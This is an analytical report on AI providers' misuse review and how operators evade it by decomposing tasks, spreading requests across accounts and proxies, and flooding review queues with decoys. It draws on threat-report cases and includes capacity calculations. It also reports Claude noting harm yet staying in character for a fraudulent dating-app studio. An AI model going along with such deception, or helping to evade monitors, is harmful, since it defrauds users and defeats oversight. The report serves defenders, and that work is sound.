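# Overwhelming AI trust-and-safety review through volume

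## How AI providers review misuse, and what an adversary gains from volume

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, forbid uses like fraud and malware, and use software and staff to find customers who break these rules. The industry calls this work trust and safety. Software does most of it because there is so much text to check. Anthropic's automated checks have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). People judge only a small part of what the software flags. The review queue consists of cases waiting for judgement by a person or by an automated investigator that is too expensive to run on everything.

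Volume can help an adversary in two ways. The first is dilution, in which an operator (the person or organisation behind a set of accounts) spreads out or pads harmful work until no single piece looks worth flagging. The second is saturation, in which an operator produces more flagged cases than reviewers can clear, whether on purpose or not.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose users appeared to be seeking remote IT jobs under invented identities, in a way that matched schemes publicly linked to North Korea. A core group ran scripts in a loop to produce résumés tailored to particular job descriptions, with consistent work histories and references. Apparent contractors asked for help with coding assignments and with application and live interview questions. Honest job-seekers ask for the same things every day, and only the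 combination of requests is fraudulent. Some requests were more unusual, such as how to make a company laptop appear to be in the country where the employer expected it. OpenAI could not assess whether the schemes succeeded.

### The stages a request can pass

The first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests based on the current message and the conversation so far. Refusing takes almost no extra computing; the main drawbacks are the training required and the honest customers the model turns away. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, reports that on biology tests Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of benign ones. A request for a software developer's résumé contains nothing that would lead such a model to refuse.

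Automated checks run during the conversation. Most providers arrange them as a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) screens everything and passes suspicious material to a slower, stronger one. For Astra, a fast classifier flags exchanges that touch on biological and chemical dangers or on cybersecurity. A second model then assesses where the response falls in OpenAI's list of threats, and the system blocks high-risk answers. An ordinary résumé concerns neither subject, so this cascade would let it through at the first step.

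These checks use a noticeable share of a provider's compute. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Cascades have reduced the compute needed. By Anthropic's own estimates, reported in *Exstill* (2026), its early classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while a later design adds roughly 1%. The later design starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activations. In tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe combined with a small separate classifier could outperform that classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute. *Exstill* also points out that the strong classifier receives only what the first screen flags. An adversary who can keep each message below the first screen's threshold therefore avoids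 the strong classifier entirely.

Other checks run afterwards and can cover a whole account. The system described in Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether repeated attempts suggest intent. Anthropic has also used language models to summarise single interactions and then summarise those summaries, typically for one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates why with a click on a website button, which may be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Later checks can use more context because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they require stored records and more computing, and the operator may already have the résumé by the time they finish.

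The companies describe the next stage, human review, differently. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement mainly about violence, says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and behaviour over time. They may find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. This suggests that a person looks at every flag, but in the Astra card OpenAI describes deeper automated review of risky accounts, with manual review "in certain cases". Microsoft brings in an employee when the automated reviewer is unsure or unavailable. Given the volumes, selective human review is more plausible. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes it explicitly, saying that staff prioritise and queue human reviews to audit the automation and decide edge cases.

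Human review takes time and reduces customers' privacy. Microsoft's reviewers work from secured workstations and need a manager's approval for access. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for an exemption from human review, although Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Cases that involve many accounts tend to go to specialist investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that these investigators study an actor's methods, try to establish who is behind the activity and ban the accounts involved. The job-application scheme called for this kind of slow, skilled review.

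Enforcement ranges from a warning to a ban. OpenAI may also apply stricter blocking to an account or restrict its access to risky capabilities. The results also affect the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses more for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and that the monitors take in more context for those accounts. Banned users can appeal, and someone must then review the decision again. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge certain decisions through a provider's internal complaints system, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

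### Three ways of spreading the work

An operator can spread work over subtasks, sessions or accounts. Splitting a harmful task into subtasks that each look benign is called decomposition, and it defeats checks on single messages. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) illustrates this with the job scheme. The harmful task was to secure a remote job under a false identity, but the model received only parts of it. The paper lists these parts as cover letters and interview questions, while OpenAI's own account mentions résumés.

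If a contractor asks for all the parts in one conversation, a check of the whole conversation covers them all. If the contractor starts a new session for each part, the provider can still connect them through the account's history. If each part is requested from a different account, the provider has to work out that the accounts belong together, or recognise from the requests that they are part of one campaign. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers all of this, describing harmful workflows built from "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

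Splitting an attack's subtasks across separate contexts makes it much harder to detect. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, gave the same monitor two versions of an attack on hacking exercises. When the subtasks shared one conversation, the monitor caught the attack essentially every time at a modest rate of false alarms. When each subtask had its own context, as if it came from a separate account, the monitor caught about 20%. The monitor was a small model from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to a provider's current system. But any monitor that scores one context at a time has no access to evidence in the others. A stateful monitor is meant to fill this gap: it stores earlier requests and evaluates new ones together with them.

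Sometimes the way a service handles requests already makes them hard to link. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the content of requests, so later checks have no earlier text to compare. Some requests through OpenAI's API also carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor that checks Astra for unauthorised actions by the model cannot connect these requests into a sequence, and a misuse monitor would have the same problem unless it had some other identifier.

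### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. To define them, suppose a provider handles 10,000 conversations in a day, and 100 of them are part of a job-application fraud.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent conversations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary conversations | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All conversations | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

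Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the cases in this queue are benign, despite the low false-positive rate, because ordinary conversations outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

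The false-positive rate also depends on who is using the service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions and 26% of expert-level ones, although larger versions generally did better on both. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's later system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic. That figure is an average, and the rate could be much higher for some groups, such as professional chemists. For job fraud, the equivalent group might be recruitment agencies and careers advisers, who have good reasons to produce résumés in bulk.

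### Why dilution and saturation need different defences

Suppose the fraudsters in the example now dilute their work, and the monitor flags only 20 of their 100 conversations. Recall drops from 80% to 20%, so the provider misses four times as much fraud. The queue also shrinks from 179 cases to 119, which a manager who watches only the backlog would take for an improvement. Finding the missing cases means examining traffic that no classifier flagged. Sumers and colleagues consider this impractical for people to do at modern volumes, and it also raises privacy concerns, which is why they are interested in automated summaries.

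Saturation leaves recall where it was. Let the monitor flag 80 of the 100 fraudulent conversations again, but add 1,000 flagged conversations from a crude spam operation and assume that staff can read 100 cases a day. If they pick cases at random, they will reach about seven of the 80. Precision has meanwhile risen to about 92%, because the spam really does break the rules. High precision is therefore no protection against a flood of genuine but minor violations. (How to size the queue, and what to read first, is a subject of its own.)

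A provider has to combine weak evidence from many requests to counter dilution. To counter saturation, it can review severe cases first, group near-identical ones so that one decision settles them all, automate the easy judgements and limit how much any operator can send. These remedies do not replace each other, and more reviewers will not find a conversation that nobody flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging may catch some diluted work, but it lengthens the queue, while raising it to relieve reviewers lets more diluted work go unflagged. A provider that can measure only one of the two problems is likely to make the other worse.

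Saturation can happen without anyone intending it. A service may gain users faster than it hires staff, or a spammer trying to sell something may use a script that triggers thousands of flags. In the job-application case, the looping scripts were obviously meant to apply for many jobs, and OpenAI does not indicate that anyone wanted to overload its staff.

The review load can grow quickly. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Anthropic does not explain this nearly eightfold rise. The total is a poor measure of human work because software may issue many bans without human review and, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, some bans are for accounts opened from unsupported locations.

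Mass enforcement creates a second queue, of appeals, which is a better guide to the demand for a second look. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. For the previous half-year, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developers' site, repeats Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to more than 10%. More mistaken bans could explain the rise, as could a different mix of cases or more generous reviewers.

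Outsiders can rarely tell whether a queue is saturated. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland and submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's European form. Nineteen got no response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A backlog could explain this, but so could a broken form or a decision to give such reports low priority.

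Volume carries a risk for the operator too. The people behind the job applications probably used AI at every step to save effort, but OpenAI observes that this also increased their exposure. Once investigators had connected the accounts, they could see the whole workflow, from the invented résumé to the delivered laptop, and share it with other companies and the authorities.

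## What provider threat reports show, and how far to trust them

Most of what outsiders know about operators with many accounts comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and accounts they have banned. OpenAI described the job-application scheme in one of these reports. The companies keep the conversations and account records to themselves, so readers have to take much of the content on trust.

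A defender reading such a report needs to work out why the operator used extra accounts. The operator may have been spreading the work thinly across them, or may have saturated the review queue, deliberately or not. A simpler explanation is that the provider kept banning accounts and the operator opened new ones to stay on the service. If so, the provider needs stricter checks on new accounts, and the extra accounts reveal little about whether reviewers were keeping up.

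### Malware and espionage in small pieces

One of the clearest cases of dilution is a malware project that OpenAI described in June 2025. A Russian-speaking developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code before switching to another. The finished program posed as a popular aiming aid for video games and could steal passwords saved in a victim's browser.

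A monitor that looked at only one of the developer's accounts would have found one programming conversation. OpenAI still caught the developer, through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but it does not explain that process or say how many accounts there were or when they were active. The developer had not been especially careful. Some of the questions were about exempting a program from Windows' built-in antivirus, which might raise suspicion even in isolation, and the error messages and code pasted into ChatGPT revealed information about the servers that controlled the malware. The developer gave up each account voluntarily and was not replacing banned ones, and nothing in the case suggests that reviewers had more than they could read.

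In October 2025 OpenAI reported a similar pattern among Korean-language accounts used to work on malware and phishing. Each account seemed to deal with one technical subject, and many were active in the same narrow periods. The operators may have separated the subjects to avoid detection, but a team of specialists with one account each would produce the same pattern. Many of the requests could equally have come from an honest programmer. Malware developers do not always spread their work across many accounts, since a Russian-speaking operator in the same report used only a few and kept returning to the same code.

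In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic assesses with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. It relied on decomposition, dividing the intrusions into tasks that seemed innocent without their context, and it told Claude that it worked for a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign.

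Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 but does not say how it detected it. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them, using Claude to help analyse the data. The case is good evidence of dilution by subtask, but it provides no evidence about dilution by account because Anthropic does not say how many accounts were involved. It also gives a rare indication of how much effort one investigation takes. Ten days is a long time to spend on a single operator, though it does not show that reviewers had a backlog.

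Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist rotated among stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider, and so hid the attacks among the legitimate owners' traffic. This is also dilution, but the activist didn't have to generate the harmless traffic because honest customers supplied it. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14.

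### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest numbers come from illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's outputs at large scale to train another model without permission. Distillation itself is a standard technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it secretly, in violation of its terms and despite its refusal to sell access in China.

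Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, in some cases with help from industry partners.

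The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models through accounts they control, hiding who the real user is. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. The operators therefore made the pattern less visible by spreading the requests across accounts and mixing them with other traffic. The proxy services also replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

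OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks on their models that month, according to Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, far fewer than in Anthropic's.

By September, Anthropic had attributed far more traffic to Chinese companies. Its report gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
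|---|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak; nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

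The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 80% of them from Alibaba. But the periods differ too much to rank the companies by total alone. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average, although Moonshot's total is larger.

Alibaba made little effort to vary its requests. According to Anthropic, it added the same instruction to each one to make Claude write out its reasoning, and this repetition makes a campaign easier to recognise from its content. The many accounts kept a huge volume of traffic flowing and provided a reserve when Anthropic banned the first pool, so the case mainly shows how banned accounts can be replaced.

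The content of requests was a weaker clue with Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic alleges that both companies silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers believed that its own model, Kimi, was answering them. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude. Many of these requests came from people doing real work, such as an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, and would have looked ordinary to a reviewer. The effect was dilution, though the companies may not have intended it, since forwarding also gave Moonshot's customers answers from another company's model.

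The forwarding makes the totals harder to interpret. Anthropic presents them all as the scale of "distillation attacks", but some of the exchanges served customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. The totals therefore measure traffic, and the companies could have obtained far fewer training examples.

Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, searched for gaps by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An experiment like this could accidentally overwhelm a review queue if each failed attempt created a case for a person to read. Anthropic does not say whether any of the attempts did.

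Alibaba's total also rose over the summer, to more than five times its earlier size by September. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. Those earlier figures covered 22 April to 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting.

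The two totals can both be right. Even if all the traffic in the June letter fell after 1 May, about 122 million exchanges would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July. That is roughly 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. The campaign may therefore have grown sharply after Anthropic identified it. Alternatively, investigators may have traced older traffic to Alibaba later, or changed how they counted. Anthropic does not reconcile the figures. The difference matters to defenders because growth after identification would suggest weak enforcement, while late tracing would suggest slow detection.

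### Fraud and virus research through resellers

Proxy services also appear in the September cases unrelated to distillation. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio obtained and rotated its access through Chinese resellers. Anthropic banned what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and accounts that the studio's employees held directly.

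The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic observes that no exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few sampled conversations, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Having more reviewers read more messages would probably have helped little, because the evidence of fraud was in the advertising and payment system. The studio's rotation of accounts is an example of replacement, but the conversations also show how thinly an operator can spread the signs of harm without disguising anything.

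Anthropic discovered the virus research after one of its classifiers blocked a request in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application involved a military research institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers sent traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. They also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

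That last arrangement dilutes the first provider's record by removing the most suspicious requests, which the operator sends elsewhere. The record then looks cleaner than the project as a whole. In this case a single blocked request exposed the platform. Anthropic says that the classifier stopped every exchange associated with the request, but human investigators had to find out who was behind it.

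Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic's classifiers let it through because the research had legitimate uses and explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. The reseller combined many people's work in one account, while the malware developer had split one person's work across many, and both practices make an account's history a poor guide to what any one person is doing. Anthropic also traced the reseller's logins to proxies used by a banned account farm, which suggests that banned accounts were also being replaced.

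A large operation may need only one account. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account belonging to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic also removed one account behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside researchers. A provider that looked only for clusters of accounts would have missed both operations.

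### How far to trust the reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Neither company publishes how many campaigns it investigated, how many of those involved several accounts, or how many it thinks it missed. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether spreading activity across accounts is common among people who misuse AI or only among the cases providers choose to publish.

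In its June letter, Anthropic linked 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, equal to about 0.2% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the virus cases alone would give a more alarming impression.

The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses. It also supports US export controls on AI chips, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its September report reflects well on its Fable model, describing how Zhipu gave up on the model because of its safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model. OpenAI was a party to the dispute covered in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI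 debates in the US* (2026), which describes two campaigns from China. One criticised the construction of data centres, and OpenAI linked the other to false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. OpenAI found little public engagement with either campaign and does not say how many ChatGPT accounts were involved.

These interests are a reason to be careful with large totals and claims about motives. They are less of a problem when a company admits something embarrassing, because it has little to gain from making that up. For example, Anthropic reports that the developers of the virus-research platform regained access within days of the bans, and that its Opus 5 model drafted the entire poxvirus application.

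Chinese officials reject the distillation claims. On 9 September 2026 the commerce ministry called the latest US accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A ministry spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique and said that some US companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar accusations and said that Beijing took intellectual property protection seriously, according to TechRadar.

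ABC News reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) says Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* either, and quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian was not a neutral observer, having previously headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later of buying records of conversations with Claude.

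Apart from flat denials, these replies mostly defend distillation as a method, which Anthropic already accepts as legitimate. None of the replies above addresses the conduct in dispute, which is the alleged use of false identities, stolen payment cards and hidden resellers. This omission does not prove the accusations, because a company may have legal reasons to stay silent, and Anthropic has not released the account records that an accused company would need to challenge a particular total.

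The US government supports Anthropic's account, though perhaps not independently. In April 2026 a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, including StepFun, which is not among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report. According to the advisory, the companies deliberately divide their traffic among several AI providers and platforms so that no single one can detect the whole campaign. If so, they were diluting their traffic across the industry, and even a perfect monitor at one provider would detect only part of it. But Anthropic had been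 sharing technical evidence with the authorities since at least February, so some of the agencies' findings may have come from Anthropic.

The advisory also contains a mistake, or at least careless wording. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant a longer period. Anthropic also made an error in its first announcement of the espionage campaign, which said the attackers' AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Neither problem undermines the main accusations, but a defender should not base a detection threshold on a single figure from any of these documents.

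Outsiders can check more in the hacking cases, because attacks leave traces on other people's systems. The activity of the Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, which Anthropic had also seen a Russian espionage group use. Such evidence confirms that the attacks were real, but only the provider is in a position to know how many AI accounts the attackers had and why.

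### Deliberate attempts to flood reviewers

None of these reports describes an operator who set out to fill an AI provider's human review queue. The closest case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government who posts on X. The user said that operators provoked Hui into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies, and that X restricted Hui's account as a result. OpenAI found that the account was restricted in late November 2025 but could not confirm whether anyone had sent the complaints.

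Even if the story is true, the plan targeted a social network's reporting system and depended on that system acting on the complaints, not on reviewers missing something. The episode shows that some operators study moderation systems and try to use volume against them. OpenAI found a cruder example in the Philippines, where accounts connected to a marketing company used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate Facebook comment sections. They posted several hundred of the about 23,000 comments on one news post. This operation targeted public discussion, not moderators' workload.

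Deliberate saturation might be rare because an operator can lose an account when it is flagged. The operators in these cases tried to avoid flags by using throwaway email addresses, innocent-looking subtasks and other people's traffic. Flooding the queue would use up many accounts and draw attention to the service. That might be worthwhile for an operator who can get accounts cheaply and needs only a few hours of cover, but none of the reported operators seems to have tried it.

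The absence of a reported case is still weak evidence that none has occurred. The detailed reports come mainly from two companies, and a campaign that overwhelmed their investigators would be among the least likely to appear in them. A company also has little reason to announce that its reviewers fell behind. A campaign that overwhelmed reviewers by accident would be just as hard to see. Alibaba's campaign continued for months, which could mean that Anthropic's staff had too many cases, that they were still gathering evidence, or that they banned accounts promptly and Alibaba kept coming back. Outsiders could distinguish these possibilities only if Anthropic published how many of the accounts its systems flagged, when, and how long each case waited for a decision.

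## Sizing the review load and deciding what people look at

A provider can estimate how many reviewers it needs from how many conversations it handles each day, how many of those conversations are harmful, the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, and how long a reviewer spends on each case. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 80 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Under 1% of the 10,080 flagged conversations are harmful. At five minutes each, they take 840 hours to review, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of 105 reviewers every day.

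False alarms account for almost all of this work, so a growing queue is poor evidence that misuse is growing. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the monitor would flag only 80 more cases, which one extra reviewer could read, whereas doubling the false-positive rate would require about 104 extra reviewers.

At the same recall, half of the queue would be harmful only if the monitor wrongly flagged just 80 of nearly 10 million harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.0008%. Even the 0.05% rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for Anthropic's later system is about 60 times as high.

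The figure of 105 reviewers is also a minimum, since it leaves no time for breaks or training. If staff work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the provider must employ 147. Reviewers also specialise, so idle staff in one queue may lack the language or training to help with another. *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's system for simulating its review queues, gives the example of a queue for hate speech in one market. Facebook's reviewers could also pass a case to a colleague, which took up two people's time, and they spent part of their day labelling examples to train the software.

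### How a backlog grows

Whether reviewers keep up depends on their utilisation, which is the number of cases arriving each day divided by the number the team can finish. In the example, each reviewer finishes 96 cases a day, so 110 reviewers can finish 10,560. With 10,080 cases arriving each day, their utilisation is about 95%.

Suppose an operator adds 5,000 decoys a day, which are conversations meant only to trigger the monitor. They make up 0.05% of the traffic, but 15,080 cases now arrive each day and the backlog grows by 4,520 a day. After a week it holds about 31,600 cases, or three days' work. If reviewers take cases in order, a harmful conversation that the monitor flags then will wait three days.

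Even a single day of decoys can cause long delays, depending on how much spare capacity the provider has.

| Reviewers | Utilisation on a normal day | Backlog after one day of 5,000 decoys | Days needed to clear it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 105 | 100% | 5,000 | never |
| 106 | 99% | 4,904 | 51 |
| 110 | 95% | 4,520 | 9.4 |
| 120 | 88% | 3,560 | 2.5 |
| 130 | 81% | 2,600 | 1.1 |

Delays rise steeply near full capacity because only spare capacity can reduce a backlog. With 110 reviewers, the team can clear 480 old cases a day on top of the new ones, but with 106 it can clear only 96.

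Ordinary random variation has a similar effect. In the standard model of a single reviewer with randomly timed cases, the average wait is the review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the utilisation. The wait is four review times at 80% utilisation, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A large team that shares one queue copes much better because reviewers become free more often. In the example, with 110 reviewers, cases would wait less than a minute on average if random variation were the only cause of delay. Surges are therefore a bigger risk to a large provider than everyday variation, and it should base its spare capacity on how quickly it wants to recover from a surge.

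All these calculations assume that reviewers judge the last case of the day as well as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires while approving or rejecting an AI coding agent's actions. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then became steadily less reliable. With that limit set at 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to judge every action. This fell to 42% when software automatically approved about a third of the actions, because the reviewer was less tired.

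Turan also simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless filler actions. If the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 filler actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. If it sent 26%, the attacker did not succeed until there were about 100 filler actions, but by 250 the reviewer was as unreliable as under the 88% policy. The simulation used an assumed fatigue curve rather than measurements, and real reviewers may tire much later or more gradually. The results are still a reason not to respond to a flood by asking the same staff to read faster.

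Reviewers may also disagree. In the same study, three language models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk. One rated 87 of 125 actions safe, while another rated only 45 safe. If real staff differ this much, a provider that wants consistent decisions will need second opinions, and having two people read every case doubles the staff needed.

### Choosing which cases to read

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to raise the score at which the monitor flags a conversation. Suppose a higher threshold halves the false-positive rate but cuts recall to 60%. The queue shrinks to about 5,060 cases, which 53 reviewers can read, but the monitor now misses 40 harmful conversations a day instead of 20. The monitor would also still flag decoys crude enough to score far above the new threshold.

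A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for changes in traffic and staffing. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem on social networks. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Their algorithm estimates the harm a post could cause if software alone moderated it, and how much reviewing it would delay other reviews, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. The post goes to a person only if the expected harm outweighs the delay. In simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that didn't account for congestion.

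An adversary might be able to exploit such a rule by submitting a flood of one type of case. The algorithm would then be less likely to send any case of that type to a person, including the serious ones. A provider that uses this approach would need to recognise the flood and exclude those cases from the count.

Another option is to read a random sample. Eleven reviewers could read one flagged case in ten, but they would see only about eight of the 80 harmful conversations. That is unacceptable if any of the others could help someone build a biological weapon. Sampling works better against persistent operators. If an operator has 20 flagged conversations, reviewers have an 88% chance of reading at least one. But if each conversation came from a different account, finding one exposes only that account until investigators link the others to it.

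Reviewers who see only flagged cases also never learn what the monitor misses, and a classifier that learns from their decisions will have the same blind spots. Lykouris and Weng address this by reserving a place in the queue for a post that would teach the software something. But random checks find missed cases very slowly when harm is rare. In the invented example, only 20 of the roughly 9.99 million unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 500,000 to expect to find one. A provider is better off measuring recall with test conversations known to be harmful, although the result may not apply to attacks unlike the tests.

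Reviewers can also start with the most severe cases. The cμ rule from queueing theory ranks each case by the harm caused by each day of delay, divided by the time the case takes to review. If two cases would cause equal harm, the quicker one goes first. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) develops a ranking method for social-media posts, whose harm depends on how many people will view them. The platform has to predict that number, and the prediction may be wrong.

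Delayed review causes a different kind of harm for an AI provider, because the user has usually already received the answer and the remaining danger is that the account will ask for more. A severe request from an account that software has already suspended can therefore be less urgent to review than a moderate one from an account that is still carrying out an attack.

Ranking by severity fails if the severity scores are wrong. Decoys about mass-casualty weapons would go to the top, and cases near the bottom might never reach a reviewer while the queue is full. The provider can limit the damage by assigning some reviewers to old and low-ranked cases.

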